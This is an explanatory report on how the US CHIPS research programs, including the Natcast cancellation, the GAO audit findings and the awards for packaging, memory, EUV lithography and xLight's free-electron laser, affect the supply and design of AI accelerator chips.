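# What the US CHIPS research programs mean for AI chips: packaging, memory, lithography, design and supply

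## What are the CHIPS research programs, and which parts of an AI chip do they touch?

The CHIPS research programs are US government programs that fund research into designing, making and packaging semiconductors. Congress authorized them in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 and gave them $11 billion in the CHIPS Act of 2022. The CHIPS Research and Development Office (the CHIPS research office) runs them from within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. The 2022 act also set aside $39 billion for a separate incentives program, which subsidizes factories and equipment. Congress acted during a global shortage of all kinds of chips, but two of the research programs deal with technologies that AI hardware depends on heavily.

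### From design to finished module

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train or run AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. It looks like one chip but contains several. *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, divides chip production into design, manufacturing on wafers, and a last stage of assembly, testing and packaging. An accelerator's processor and memory are designed and manufactured separately and are joined only in the last stage.

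Engineers at American companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom write code that describes what the processor should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns this code into a layout of billions of transistors and checks it for errors. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and the German-owned Siemens EDA sell most of this software.

The layout then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. For each layer of the pattern, the foundry coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects the layer onto the film, and etches or deposits material to match. The finest layers need EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells the machines. ASML's newer High NA EUV machines print finer features because their optics have a larger numerical aperture, which means they gather light from a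 wider range of angles. The finished piece of silicon is the logic die, which does the accelerator's computing. TSMC makes most of the world's leading logic dies, the bulk of them in Taiwan. Its nearest rivals are Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States.

A logic die can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows that gap. The manufacturer stacks eight or more thin memory dies and runs vertical wires through them. The stack sits beside the logic die, so data travels a short distance over many wires at once. Three companies dominate the supply: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron, an American company that makes most of its memory in Asia.

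Advanced packaging joins the pieces with far denser connections than a circuit board allows. Most leading accelerators use a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet whose fine wiring connects them. It mounts the interposer on a substrate, the base layer that connects the chips to the board. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan. Japanese and Taiwanese firms such as Ibiden and Unimicron supply many of the substrates.

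Packaging used to mostly protect the chip. It now also limits performance, partly because a lithography machine can expose only a small area at a time, so bigger processors have to be made by joining several dies. According to GAO, denser connections between chips save energy and matter more as transistors get harder to shrink. The same packaging methods let designers assemble a processor from chiplets, small chips with one function each. They also allow co-packaged optics, which replace some of the electrical wiring with optical links inside the package.

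After testing, the package goes onto a circuit board with power-conversion chips and cooling hardware. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then build the finished modules into servers. The United States is strong in design but depends on East Asia for most of the physical steps that follow.

### What the law requires

The 2021 law requires Commerce to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC) together with the Secretary of Defense. The center must be a public-private consortium that includes companies, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. Its main task is advanced research and prototyping, the step between a laboratory result and a factory process. The law also requires an investment fund for start-ups, in partnership with the private sector, and efforts to bring more students into the field. Most of this work applies to the early stages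 of making an accelerator, when the logic die is designed and manufactured.

Commerce must also establish a National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program (NAPMP), which has the narrower mandate of strengthening advanced assembly, testing and packaging in the United States, in coordination with the NSTC. Packaging connects the logic die to its memory.

The programs overlap, because packaging is also the first of four technical areas that the law requires the NSTC to emphasize. The others are materials characterization and testing, automated maintenance of chipmaking machinery, and measurement methods for verifying the security and origin of chips. The list doesn't include memory or AI as separate areas, so HBM is covered mainly through packaging and general chip research.

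Under the two remaining programs, NIST must carry out its own microelectronics research, largely on measurement, and Commerce may choose to create up to three manufacturing institutes. An Industrial Advisory Committee with members from companies, federal laboratories and universities is supposed to guide all of the programs.

### Natcast, and what replaced it

Commerce first entrusted the NSTC to a new nonprofit, Natcast. In April 2023 NIST advertised for members of a selection committee, which chose the board that formed Natcast. Between November 2023 and January 2025 Commerce signed agreements with Natcast worth $7.4 billion, about two thirds of all the research money. Up to $6.3 billion of this was for running the center over ten years, according to *Department of Commerce Finalizes Long-Term Partnership with Natcast*. The other $1.1 billion came from the packaging program.

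Natcast planned three facilities:

- The EUV Accelerator, a lithography research site whose name has nothing to do with AI accelerators. Natcast made an $825 million subaward to another nonprofit, NY Creates, to operate it.
- A prototyping facility in Arizona, in partnership with Arizona State University, for trying out new materials and devices. It was also to hold a packaging pilot line, a small production line for proving a process before a factory adopts it.
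- A Design and Collaboration Facility, where members could work on shared problems, among them access to secure cloud services.

About 200 companies and academic institutions registered as members. The first facility was the furthest along. NY Creates had begun hiring staff and acquiring equipment for it, while the Arizona subaward was still preliminary.

In August 2025 Commerce canceled Natcast's award by letter. It cited the Government Corporation Control Act, which forbids an agency to establish a corporation that acts as an agency unless a law specifically authorizes it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had concluded that Commerce in effect established Natcast, that Natcast acted as an agency, and that the CHIPS Act did not specifically authorize this. The office had earlier told Commerce that the arrangement was lawful, but it reversed itself after finding errors in its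 own reasoning. Commerce officials also told GAO they had changed course to match the current administration's priorities, so the law may not have been the whole reason. Natcast laid off its employees and closed in September 2025.

That month the CHIPS research office issued a broad agency announcement, an open call for proposals through which it now makes most awards. NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2026), the version amended in April 2026, lets American companies, universities and other organizations propose projects with budgets of at least $10 million. Applicants first send a short white paper, and the office invites those it favors to submit more. The examples of eligible work cover much of how an accelerator is designed and made: lithography, new memory devices, advanced packaging and design automation. AI is a priority topic, alongside quantum technology and biotechnology,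 but only where it bears on microelectronics, so research on compute efficiency or new memory stacks qualifies and general AI applications do not. The office planned to stop taking applications on September 15, 2026, for a system upgrade, and to reopen in November.

The NSTC also received a new charter in April 2026, under which Commerce will operate the center itself. The amended announcement added an investment fund that lets the office buy a stake in a company without tying the money to a particular research project.

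The other large change is that an applicant may have to give the government shares, warrants (rights to buy shares later), licenses to intellectual property or a share of revenue. Commerce had already tried this with factory subsidies in August 2025, when it took 9.9 percent of Intel in return for loosening the terms of the company's funding. In research, the stakes are minority and non-controlling, but the terms can be demanding. *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (Ivezic, 2026) reports from securities filings that three quantum computing companies, D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum, each handed over shares worth their full $100 million award at signing, though they receive about half the cash only after meeting milestones. Under the new terms, each company does its own research and the public gets a financial stake in the result, whereas Natcast's members would have shared laboratories and equipment.

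### What the auditors found

Very little of the $11 billion has left the government. By July 2026 Commerce had canceled awards worth about $7.8 billion. Of that, $7.4 billion was for Natcast, and nearly all the rest was $285 million for an institute on digital twins (virtual models of production lines) and one of three $100 million packaging awards.

GAO put total spending at $506.8 million, about 5 percent of the appropriation. The largest part, $347.3 million, funded 65 in-house NIST research projects in metrology, the science of measurement, which factories need to find defects and control quality. One is developing reference standards for high-purity solids, and another is working on 3D imaging of features below a chip's surface. As of May 2026, the projects had produced or were working on 91 publications and 25 standards. This research can help with any kind of chip, including the parts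 of an accelerator, but it does not create a packaging line or a memory process.

Another $79.2 million went to administration, and $64.1 million went to closing Natcast, covering costs, such as leases, that Commerce could not recover. Outside recipients got $16.1 million, which equals the $11.3 million paid to one packaging awardee plus $4.8 million in small-business awards. That figure therefore seems to leave out the $17.3 million that Commerce had paid to the digital-twin institute, whose closing costs Commerce was still working out in May 2026. The items also carry different dates, from December 2025 to July 2026, so the total is best read as a close estimate. For comparison, the incentives program had paid out $13.1 billion by April 2026.

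GAO's main finding was that Commerce had no detailed plan or timeline for meeting the law's requirements. The new NSTC charter lists the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation as members, but as of May 2026 Commerce had not engaged with any of them. Commerce had also created the investment fund without the private sector, although the law makes the private sector a partner in the fund. It had let the Industrial Advisory Committee lapse in November 2025, and it had not explained how, if at all, its new awards served the programs Congress had ordered. According to GAO, the change of approach to the NSTC resulted in the loss of at least two years of planning time, in addition to the $64.1 million.

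GAO recommended that Commerce produce a plan and timeline for the NSTC and another for the advisory committee. For packaging, it recommended that Commerce either decide promptly on the two remaining awards or plan how to meet the law's requirements without them. It asked for all three within a year. Commerce agreed with the recommendations, which GAO lists as open. By agreeing, Commerce committed to planning, but not to spending any particular amount on packaging or a shared research center.

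### Where the money has gone since September 2025

Commerce usually announces research money twice, first in a letter of intent (a preliminary agreement that still needs review) and again when it signs the final award. The table counts each project once, at its latest known stage, and covers announcements up to late November 2026. Most of the amounts are maximums.

| Purpose | Final awards ($ million) | Letters of intent ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
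|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | 1,913 | 100 | 2,013 |
| AI computing | 0 | 874 | 874 |
| Power chips | 250 | 333 | 583 |
| Materials | 500 | 56 | 556 |
| Lithography | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| All purposes | 2,813 | 1,363 | 4,176 |

Quantum computing accounts for nearly half of the total and more than two thirds of the money in final awards. The funding began in May 2026 with nine letters of intent, listed in NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies*. Five became final on September 8, worth $775 million together (Hsiao, 2026, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*). The largest, $375 million, went to the chipmaker GlobalFoundries for a quantum foundry. A week later, IBM (2026) announced a final award of $1 billion to its subsidiary Anderon, which will make wafers for quantum computers. In November, NIST announced up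 to $100 million for Atom Computing (*Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing*, 2026) and, on November 24, up to $38 million for Diraq. The ninth company, Infleqtion, appears still to have only its letter, for $100 million. Quantum computers are a different kind of machine from AI accelerators, and these awards do nothing directly for the supply of accelerators.

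Most of the power-chip money is for energy uses. I-Pulse received a final award of $250 million for silicon-carbide chips that withstand harsh conditions, and the uses NIST named include geothermal energy and mining. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) covers four more projects, which have only letters of intent so far, despite the headline. Helion could receive $175 million and Commonwealth Fusion Systems $85 million, both for work related to fusion power. Vertical Semiconductor's $73 million is more closely tied to AI, since its gallium nitride chips are meant to deliver power more efficiently in advanced computing. The fourth company, Sibelco, purifies quartz for chipmaking equipment, so its $56 million is listed under materials in the table, along with SandboxAQ's $500 million award for AI-assisted materials research. The only lithography award is to xLight,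 for a new EUV light source.

Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, describes American policy as moving from subsidies for foundries toward support for a broad AI compute stack. The research money only partly fits that description, because the seven projects aimed directly at AI computing, in optics, memory, packaging and new processor types, make up about a fifth of the total. All seven come from one set of letters of intent in July 2026, and Commerce made their final awards conditional on further diligence and approval (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*).

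## What have the programs done for packaging, chiplets and memory?

Commerce planned to spend almost $3 billion on packaging research. Nearly all of that work has stopped or never began, and only one substrate project received any money, about $11 million. In July 2026 Commerce proposed a smaller group of projects worth up to $874 million, including one for a new kind of memory, but none of them appears to have a final award yet.

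### How a package feeds a processor with data

A silicon interposer starts as an ordinary wafer. The manufacturer etches deep holes into it, fills them with copper to form vertical wires, and prints several layers of fine wiring on top. It then places tested logic dies and HBM stacks face down on the wafer. Each rests on thousands of solder bumps spaced a few tens of micrometers apart. Resin fills the gap underneath to protect the joints.

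Next, the manufacturer grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper wires show, adds larger bumps there, and saws the wafer into separate modules. Each module goes onto a substrate, which brings in power and widens the spacing of the connections to match a circuit board. For some of its largest packages, TSMC replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges set in an organic layer, because very large sheets of silicon are fragile and hard to make.

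The fine wiring matters because HBM gets its speed from using many connections at once. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data lines. At 9.6 gigabits per second per line, it transfers about 9,830 gigabits, or 1.23 terabytes, per second. The next generation, HBM4, has 2,048 lines. At the industry standard of 8 gigabits per second per line, an HBM4 stack transfers 2.05 terabytes per second, two thirds more than the HBM3E stack even though each line is slower.

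A stack is about 11 millimeters wide, so more than 90 data lines have to leave each millimeter of its edge. An ordinary circuit board has room for perhaps five to ten wires per millimeter on each layer.

This bandwidth often limits how fast an accelerator can run a language model. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory. If those weights take up 100 gigabytes and the accelerator's eight HBM3E stacks together supply about 9.8 terabytes per second, each read takes about 10 milliseconds. A single user can then get at most about 100 tokens per second, however fast the logic die computes. Operators can serve many users with each read of the weights, which partly offsets this limit, but the accelerator must also read separate data for each user's conversation.

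### Why designers split processors into chiplets

Larger dies are more likely to contain a manufacturing defect. A simple model is Y = exp(−DA), where Y is the yield, or the share of dies that work, D is the average number of defects per square centimeter, and A is the die's area in square centimeters. It assumes that defects fall at random and that any one of them ruins a die. With D = 0.1, the yield is exp(−0.8), or about 45 percent, for a die of 8 square centimeters and exp(−0.2), or about 82 percent, for a chiplet of 2 square centimeters.

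Four such chiplets can replace the large die, but this saves silicon only if the manufacturer tests them before joining them. If it joined four untested chiplets, all four would work only 45 percent of the time, the same as the large die. Testing first means it discards only the bad chiplets, so each working processor uses about 9.8 square centimeters of silicon, compared with 17.8 for the single large die.

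Assembly failures offset some of this saving. If each attachment to the interposer succeeds 99 percent of the time, all nine attachments in a package with one large die and eight HBM stacks succeed about 91 percent of the time. Splitting the die into four chiplets raises the number of attachments to twelve and lowers the success rate to about 89 percent. Almost three more packages in every hundred therefore fail, and each failure can waste eight good memory stacks, which cost far more than the silicon saved on one processor. Chiplets also need extra area and power for the links between them.

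The formula overstates the disadvantage of large dies, because designers include spare cores and switch off the broken ones. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators join two dies, each close to the largest size a lithography machine can print, so the main purpose of joining them is to get a bigger processor. AMD's MI300 accelerators use more and smaller chiplets.

### The packaging research that Commerce planned

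In October 2024 NIST invited proposals for up to $1.55 billion of packaging research, with awards to last five years. NIST's *National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program (NAPMP) Advanced Packaging Research and Development (R&D)* gave high-performance computing and low-power electronics as example applications and described both as necessary for AI.

| Research area | Budget ($ million) | Largest single award ($ million) |
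|---|---|---|
| Equipment and processes | 450 | 150 |
| Chiplets | 300 | 75 |
| Power delivery and cooling | 250 | 50 |
| Connectors, including optical and radio links | 250 | 100 |
| Design software | 250 | 100 |

NIST set aside another $50 million for prototypes. Its longer-term goal was to have, within a decade, a profitable American industry that could package advanced chips made in the United States or abroad.

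The areas follow from the problems of putting more dies into one package. The package needs more current, gives off more heat in a small space, and needs faster links to other packages. Chiplets from different companies also need common standards before a designer can combine them. NIST's slides for applicants, *Advanced Packaging Research & Development Proposer's Day* (2024), describe a future package with connections less than 10 micrometers apart and a single substrate in place of today's several levels. Halving the spacing fits four times as many connections into the same area, so going from 40 micrometers, typical of today's solder bumps, to 10 would fit 16 times as many. The slides also call for removing heat and delivering power on both sides of the package.

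Applicants had to send short concept papers by December 20, 2024, a month before the change of administration. The call appears to have produced no awards. GAO's account of the packaging program through July 2026 lists none.

In January 2025, under an earlier call, Commerce gave $100 million each to three projects on substrates and related materials, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces $1.4 Billion in Final Awards*. Ordinary substrates have a core of resin and glass fiber, which expands more than silicon when heated. In a large package, the difference can bend the substrate and strain the joints. Absolics, in Georgia, was to develop substrates with a glass core, which is stiffer and flatter and can expand at a rate closer to silicon's. Applied Materials, in California, was to develop a silicon core, which expands at the same rate as the dies and can carry very fine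 wiring.

Arizona State University took a different approach, fan-out packaging, in which the manufacturer sets the dies in molded resin and prints wiring across both. The connections can then spread beyond the edges of each die without a separate interposer. The university planned to work with 300-millimeter wafers and 600-millimeter panels. A square panel has about five times the area of the wafer, which could make each package cheaper. According to NIST, no company offered this kind of manufacturing commercially in the United States at the time.

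The largest packaging award was $1.1 billion for Natcast to run a pilot line in Tempe, Arizona. The line was to have a complete baseline process, so that a researcher could change one step and see whether the whole package still worked. It would also have connected the other projects, because NIST told applicants to the 2024 call that their results had to feed into it. The prototype money depended on the line being ready. Commerce ended the plan when it canceled Natcast's award in August 2025. It recovered most of the money it had paid Natcast, but GAO gives no separate figure for packaging.

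The substrate projects did little better. According to GAO, one recipient received about $11.3 million for milestones it had reached by April 2025. It kept meeting milestones for ten more months, but Commerce paid for none of them, and the recipient stopped work in February 2026. Commerce terminated a second award in April 2026 before paying anything, and the third recipient has also received nothing. GAO does not say which recipient had which outcome, but it calls the holder of the terminated award a company, so that award must have belonged to Absolics or Applied Materials.

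In July 2026 Commerce was still deciding whether to change or cancel the other two awards. It told GAO that it was in contact with the recipients, and it does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. If it cancels the awards, the recipients can apply again under the broad agency announcement, but they are not guaranteed funding.

### Optics and packaging in the July 2026 letters

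The seven letters of intent cover a wider range of technologies than the old packaging program. The three largest projects, from GlobalFoundries, Kepler and Multibeam, account for nearly 80 percent of the $874 million, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. The lack of final awards is not yet unusual, because the quantum companies waited roughly four to six months for theirs.

GlobalFoundries could receive up to $300 million for co-packaged optics. Large AI models run on many accelerators, which constantly exchange results. Electrical signals fade quickly at high data rates, so longer links use light. In most data centers, a plug at the edge of the equipment converts the electrical signal to light. The signal must cross the circuit board to reach the plug, and keeping it readable takes a good deal of power. Co-packaged optics move the conversion to a small chip inside the processor's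 package, which shortens the electrical path to millimeters. A laser supplies steady light, tiny modulators vary it to encode the data, and detectors at the other end turn it back into an electrical signal.

This helps with traffic between accelerators, a growing bottleneck according to the chip industry website AnySilicon, but it does not speed up the connection between a logic die and its HBM. The technology is probably the most mature of the seven. Broadcom and Nvidia already sell network switches that use it, and GlobalFoundries has an existing optical chip process to build on, as The Quantum Insider's *GlobalFoundries Secures $300 Million CHIPS Award for Silicon Photonics Research* notes. The money would mainly bring more of the work to the United States sooner. NIST expects it to speed up domestic research by two to three years.

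GlobalFoundries has two other sources of CHIPS money for related work. In October 2026 Commerce agreed to redirect up to $955 million of the company's existing factory award to its plants in New York and Vermont, partly for optical chips and packaging (Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries' CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment*). That award comes from the incentives program, and its total did not grow. The company's $375 million quantum award also includes some research on advanced packaging (NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries*, 2026).

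Multibeam could receive up to $140 million to develop denser wiring between chips. Chipmakers normally print wiring by projecting light through a mask, a plate that holds the pattern. One exposure covers less than 9 square centimeters, so a large interposer needs several precisely aligned exposures, and changing the design can require new masks. Multibeam's machine draws the pattern directly on the wafer with electron beams, so engineers can change a design by editing a file. In Electronics360's *Memory, optics, packaging* (2026), the company's president says its system also cuts the power used for chip-to-chip communication more than tenfold.

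Electron beams are slow because they trace a pattern bit by bit, while exposure through a mask patterns a whole area at once. Multibeam makes up part of the difference by running several beam columns in parallel. Its machine is already in its second generation, but the packaging process around it still needs development. The machine will probably suit prototypes and specialized products before accelerators that sell in the millions.

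Two smaller projects deal with materials. Thintronics could receive up to $50 million for a version of the insulating film between a substrate's wiring layers that absorbs less of a fast signal. The company says a single foreign supplier, presumably Ajinomoto of Japan, has about 98 percent of the market for such insulating films. A second source would be useful even if its film were no better. Aeluma could receive up to $30 million for lasers and light detectors that don't use indium phosphide, a material that usually comes in small, expensive wafers. It builds them on wafers of up to 300 millimeters, the standard size in modern chip factories, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Aeluma to get $30m in CHIPS funding*. Cheaper lasers and detectors would make optical links easier to produce in large numbers.

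The other two have little to do with packaging or memory. Extropic could receive up to $75 million for a processor that uses the natural electrical noise in transistors to draw random samples from a probability distribution the user sets. A GPU calculates such samples with ordinary arithmetic. Extropic's supporters expect energy savings of several orders of magnitude, but only for work that consists largely of sampling, and most of the computation in today's language models is matrix multiplication. OBSIDIA Semiconductors could receive up to $34 million for equipment that finds counterfeit or malicious parts without damaging them. That could make the supply of AI hardware safer, but would not make the hardware faster or more plentiful.

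### Making memory and connecting it

The substrate awards and the Arizona pilot line dealt with packaging, so they could have helped connect HBM to processors but would not have produced any HBM.

Commerce has supported HBM manufacturing mainly through the incentives program. In 2024, for example, it offered SK Hynix up to $450 million toward a US plant for packaging HBM, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces Preliminary Terms with SK hynix*.

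Kepler, a California start-up, is the exception in the research funding. It could receive up to $245 million for memory based on ferroelectric materials and three-dimensional structures. Ordinary memory stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and a smaller capacitor holds less charge to detect. A ferroelectric material has an electric polarization that a voltage can flip, and it stays flipped after the voltage is removed. In principle, this lets a cell keep its data with less power, while building upward fits more cells into the same area.

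The project addresses a shortage of memory close to the processor. According to *Kepler bets HBM can scale without EUV* (Liang, 2026), Kepler plans to make HBM without EUV lithography, which could let more factories produce it. The company also says its material can increase the density of SRAM, the small, fast memory on the logic die. If that works, an accelerator could keep more data on the die and fetch less from HBM.

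Ferroelectric memory has been sold since the 1990s, but only in small capacities, and Kepler has yet to show that it can manufacture its version in volume. The company spent seven years in secrecy and has $468 million in total funding. *Stealth Startup Kepler Computing Says It Cracked the AI Memory Shortage* (Patel, 2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, reports that Kepler had processed only about 2,000 wafers by September 2026. A large memory factory can start that many in a day. Kepler's material also contains iron, which can contaminate other chips on a production line, so GlobalFoundries, its manufacturing partner, needs dedicated equipment or a way to seal the material in.

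GlobalFoundries has converted a production line for the process in eight months, while such conversions usually take about two years. Kepler planned to ship its first HBM samples by the end of 2026, increase production in Singapore in 2027, and start making chips in the United States in 2028. By then the three established suppliers will probably be selling memory faster than today's HBM4, and Kepler will have to compete with it.

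## What have they funded in lithography and AI-driven chip design?

The federal lithography center in Albany, New York, lost its $825 million award within weeks of opening. The only lithography award since then is $150 million for xLight, a start-up that plans to begin using a prototype light source in 2028. The Commerce Department also planned more than half a billion dollars of work on design software and AI-assisted manufacturing, but most of it ended early or never began. AI has become useful in several parts of chip design, mainly through companies' own spending.

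### How an EUV machine makes its light

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, less than a tenth of the 193 nanometers that the previous generation of machines uses. Nearly every material absorbs it, including air and glass, so EUV machines work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

*FELs and the Future of Lithography*, by Black, Nguyen and colleagues, describes how the light source works. A generator shoots 50,000 droplets of molten tin into a chamber every second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disk, and a stronger pulse turns the disk into a plasma hotter than 200,000°C. Electrons in the plasma drop to lower energy levels and give off EUV light. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it to the scanner, which projects the pattern onto the wafer. Hydrogen flows through the chamber to keep tin debris off the mirror, but the mirror still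 wears out.

This wastes almost all of the energy. Black and colleagues, who all work for xLight, estimate that the source needs about 1 megawatt of electricity to produce 500 watts of usable light, an efficiency of 0.05 percent. Figures from Chinese media in TrendForce's *Musk Signals Interest in FEL-EUV for Terafab* (2026) imply an efficiency of 0.02 to 0.1 percent. The scanner then loses most of that light. If each mirror reflects 70 percent of the light, less than 3 percent is left after ten reflections.

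### Why source power limits output

The time a machine spends on each wafer depends on how much light the wafer needs and how fast the light arrives:

time per wafer = dose × exposed area / power at the wafer + handling time

The dose is the energy that the light-sensitive coating, or resist, needs per square centimeter. At an illustrative dose of 30 millijoules per square centimeter, exposing the whole of a 300-millimeter wafer, or 707 square centimeters, takes about 21.2 joules. If 1 watt reaches the wafer, the exposure lasts 21.2 seconds. If loading, aligning and moving the wafer adds 10 seconds, each wafer takes 31.2 seconds, which is about 115 wafers an hour.

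Doubling the power halves the exposure time but doesn't change the handling time, so the machine processes about 175 wafers an hour rather than the 230 it would reach if throughput also doubled. Even with unlimited power, handling time would limit it to 360 an hour.

More power also helps with finer patterns, because light arrives as separate photons. At 30 millijoules per square centimeter, about 20 EUV photons land on each square nanometer. A square 10 nanometers wide gets about 2,000 of them, and chance makes that number vary by about 2 percent. A square 5 nanometers wide gets about 500, and that number varies by more than 4 percent. These random differences can break a wire or join two that should be separate.

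Restoring the original precision on the smaller square takes four times the dose. At 1 watt, the higher dose would cut output in the example to about 38 wafers an hour. A source four times as powerful would bring it back to 115. Chipmakers can therefore use extra power to make more wafers, reduce defects, or do some of both.

### What High NA changes

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print is roughly k × wavelength / NA, where NA is the numerical aperture and k depends on the rest of the process. Standard EUV machines have an NA of 0.33, and High NA machines have 0.55. With k at 0.32, the limit falls from about 13 nanometers to 8. In principle, that fits about 2.8 times as many features into the same area. Chipmakers can also print some layers in one exposure instead of several.

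High NA has drawbacks for AI accelerators in particular. Its optics shrink the pattern more in one direction than in the other, so a single exposure covers only half the usual area, about 4.3 square centimeters. The largest accelerator dies are close to 8 square centimeters, so designers would have to split them into smaller dies or join two exposures very precisely. The smaller field also requires more movements per wafer, which adds handling time. Hosler, Wood and Barletta argued years ago that half-size exposures, combined with the higher dose High NA needs, would require much more source power.

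Intel has gone furthest with the new High NA machines. *Intel Makes Chipmaking History With High-NA EUV Panther Lake Production* (Killian, 2026) reports that the company now uses one to produce a laptop processor. By September 2026 Intel had run a million wafers through High NA machines, about three quarters of the world total, according to *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers* (Amir, 2026). Intel expects high-volume manufacturing in 2028, according to *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* (Tom's Hardware). TSMC said in 2025 that its A14 process, also due in 2028, would not need High NA.

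### Two research centers in Albany

Public research helped create EUV lithography. According to the Department of Energy's *Basic to Breakthrough* (2026), its Berkeley laboratory began developing the technique in the late 1990s and in 2001 joined SEMATECH, an industry consortium, to continue the work. EUV reached commercial production only in 2019.

The federal EUV Accelerator was supposed to give American researchers shared access to EUV lithography machines. Natcast said the center began operating at the Albany NanoTech Complex on July 1, 2025. It opened with equipment already on the site, but had only weeks to do research under the federal program before Commerce canceled Natcast's award that August.

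In December 2023, New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced a separate $10 billion High NA initiative at the same complex. I-Connect007's *NY Lands First National Semiconductor Facility* includes a statement crediting the state's investment with winning the federal center for Albany. The two projects were meant to reinforce each other, but the state's did not depend on the federal award.

The High NA center opened on November 30, 2026. According to *Albany chip research center opens after its first wafer runs* (2026), the state is contributing $1 billion to the wider initiative and industry partners $9 billion. Companies working on it include ASML, IBM, Micron, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, which supplied the equipment that coats wafers with resist and develops the pattern after exposure. The center's building should be finished in early 2027.

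The first wafers showed that the machine's EUV light reaches a wafer and exposes the resist. This early test shows little about how fine a pattern the machine can print repeatedly or how many working chips would result. The machine still had to complete qualification, the checks before regular use. The governor's office expected that to take only days, after which partners could begin testing materials and processes.

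Intel was already using High NA in production by then, so Albany's main contribution will be to give universities and small materials companies access to a machine. They cannot buy one, because it costs several hundred million dollars, and chipmakers have little reason to lend out their own. The EUV Accelerator was meant to provide the same access, and New York and its partners have now provided part of it without the federal award.

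### xLight's free-electron laser

The CHIPS research office still has one project at the Albany site, with xLight, a California company chaired by former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger. The office signed a letter of intent with xLight in December 2025, and NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026) records the final award of $150 million on June 2, 2026. NIST said that under the letter, Commerce would receive $150 million of equity in the company.

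xLight wants to replace the tin plasma with a free-electron laser. A particle accelerator first brings electrons almost to the speed of light. The electrons then pass through an undulator, a long row of magnets with alternating poles, which makes them swing from side to side and give off light. The light acts back on the electrons and sorts them into thin bunches one wavelength apart. All the electrons in a bunch then radiate in step, so the light grows rapidly stronger.

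Black and colleagues give the formula for its wavelength:

λ = λᵤ / (2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

Here λᵤ is the distance over which the magnet pattern repeats, γ measures the electrons' energy, and K depends on the strength of the magnets. With a pattern that repeats every 3 centimeters and K equal to 1, producing light of 13.5 nanometers requires a γ of about 1,290, or an electron energy of about 660 million electronvolts. Raising the energy by roughly 40 percent would halve the wavelength, whereas a plasma source would need a different element to do so.

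The electrons keep most of their energy after making light. xLight plans to send them back through the accelerator to recover that energy for the next electrons. Black and colleagues project that one such system could deliver 2,000 watts to each of eight scanners while drawing 4 megawatts. Eight tin sources would draw 8.8 megawatts to deliver 500 watts each. The free-electron laser would use about a ninth of the electricity per watt of light, but nobody has yet built one that supplies a chip factory.

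xLight plans to start using its prototype in Albany in 2028 and to demonstrate it on existing EUV machines. A roadmap by the company's chief executive, Kelez, in *Reviving Moore's Law with an EUV FEL*, runs to 2030 and includes three production systems. The federal award is large compared with xLight's previous funding round, which raised $40 million from private investors in July 2025. By June 2026 the company was in talks to raise another $350 million, according to Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*.

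Even if xLight's laser succeeds, a factory would still need ASML's scanner, with its mirrors, moving stages and controls, because the laser supplies only the light. ASML gives xLight basic support but prefers its own source. *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source* (Van Gerven, 2025) reports that ASML plans to reach 1,000 watts with tin, and that beyond that, the stages' acceleration and the resist's sensitivity would limit output.

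In February 2026, ASML said it had demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, up from about 600 watts in its current machines, and expected output to rise from about 220 to 330 wafers an hour by 2030. If the earlier example's 1 watt at the wafer comes from a 500-watt source, a 1,000-watt source would give 175 wafers an hour and xLight's 2,000-watt source about 235. That is about twice the original 115, but only a third more than ASML's improved tin source would give. xLight's advantage would be larger for patterns that need a high dose.

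Reliability is probably the hardest problem. A broken tin source stops one scanner, while a broken free-electron laser could stop every scanner connected to it, up to 16 in xLight's latest description (xLight, 2026). xLight acknowledged in *High-average-power ERL FEL for EUV Lithography* (Nguyen, 2024) that laboratory accelerators of this kind are available only about 90 percent of the time. It proposes installing two lasers to reach 98 percent. If the lasers fail independently, both will be down only about 1 percent of the time, so the target is reasonable in theory. But the second laser adds cost, and a fault in shared power or cooling could stop both.

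The strength of the light also varies from pulse to pulse. Nguyen replies that each point on the wafer receives about 10,000 pulses, so random variations shrink by a factor of 100, the square root of that number. A 10 percent variation between pulses would become 0.1 percent. Slow drifts do not average out this way, so the laser would need other controls for them.

Another concern is speckle, a grainy pattern that appears when very orderly light waves interfere. xLight expects the many small mirrors in ASML's scanner to split the light into separate paths and smooth out the pattern. It also says light concentrated at the wavelengths the mirrors reflect best will heat them less.

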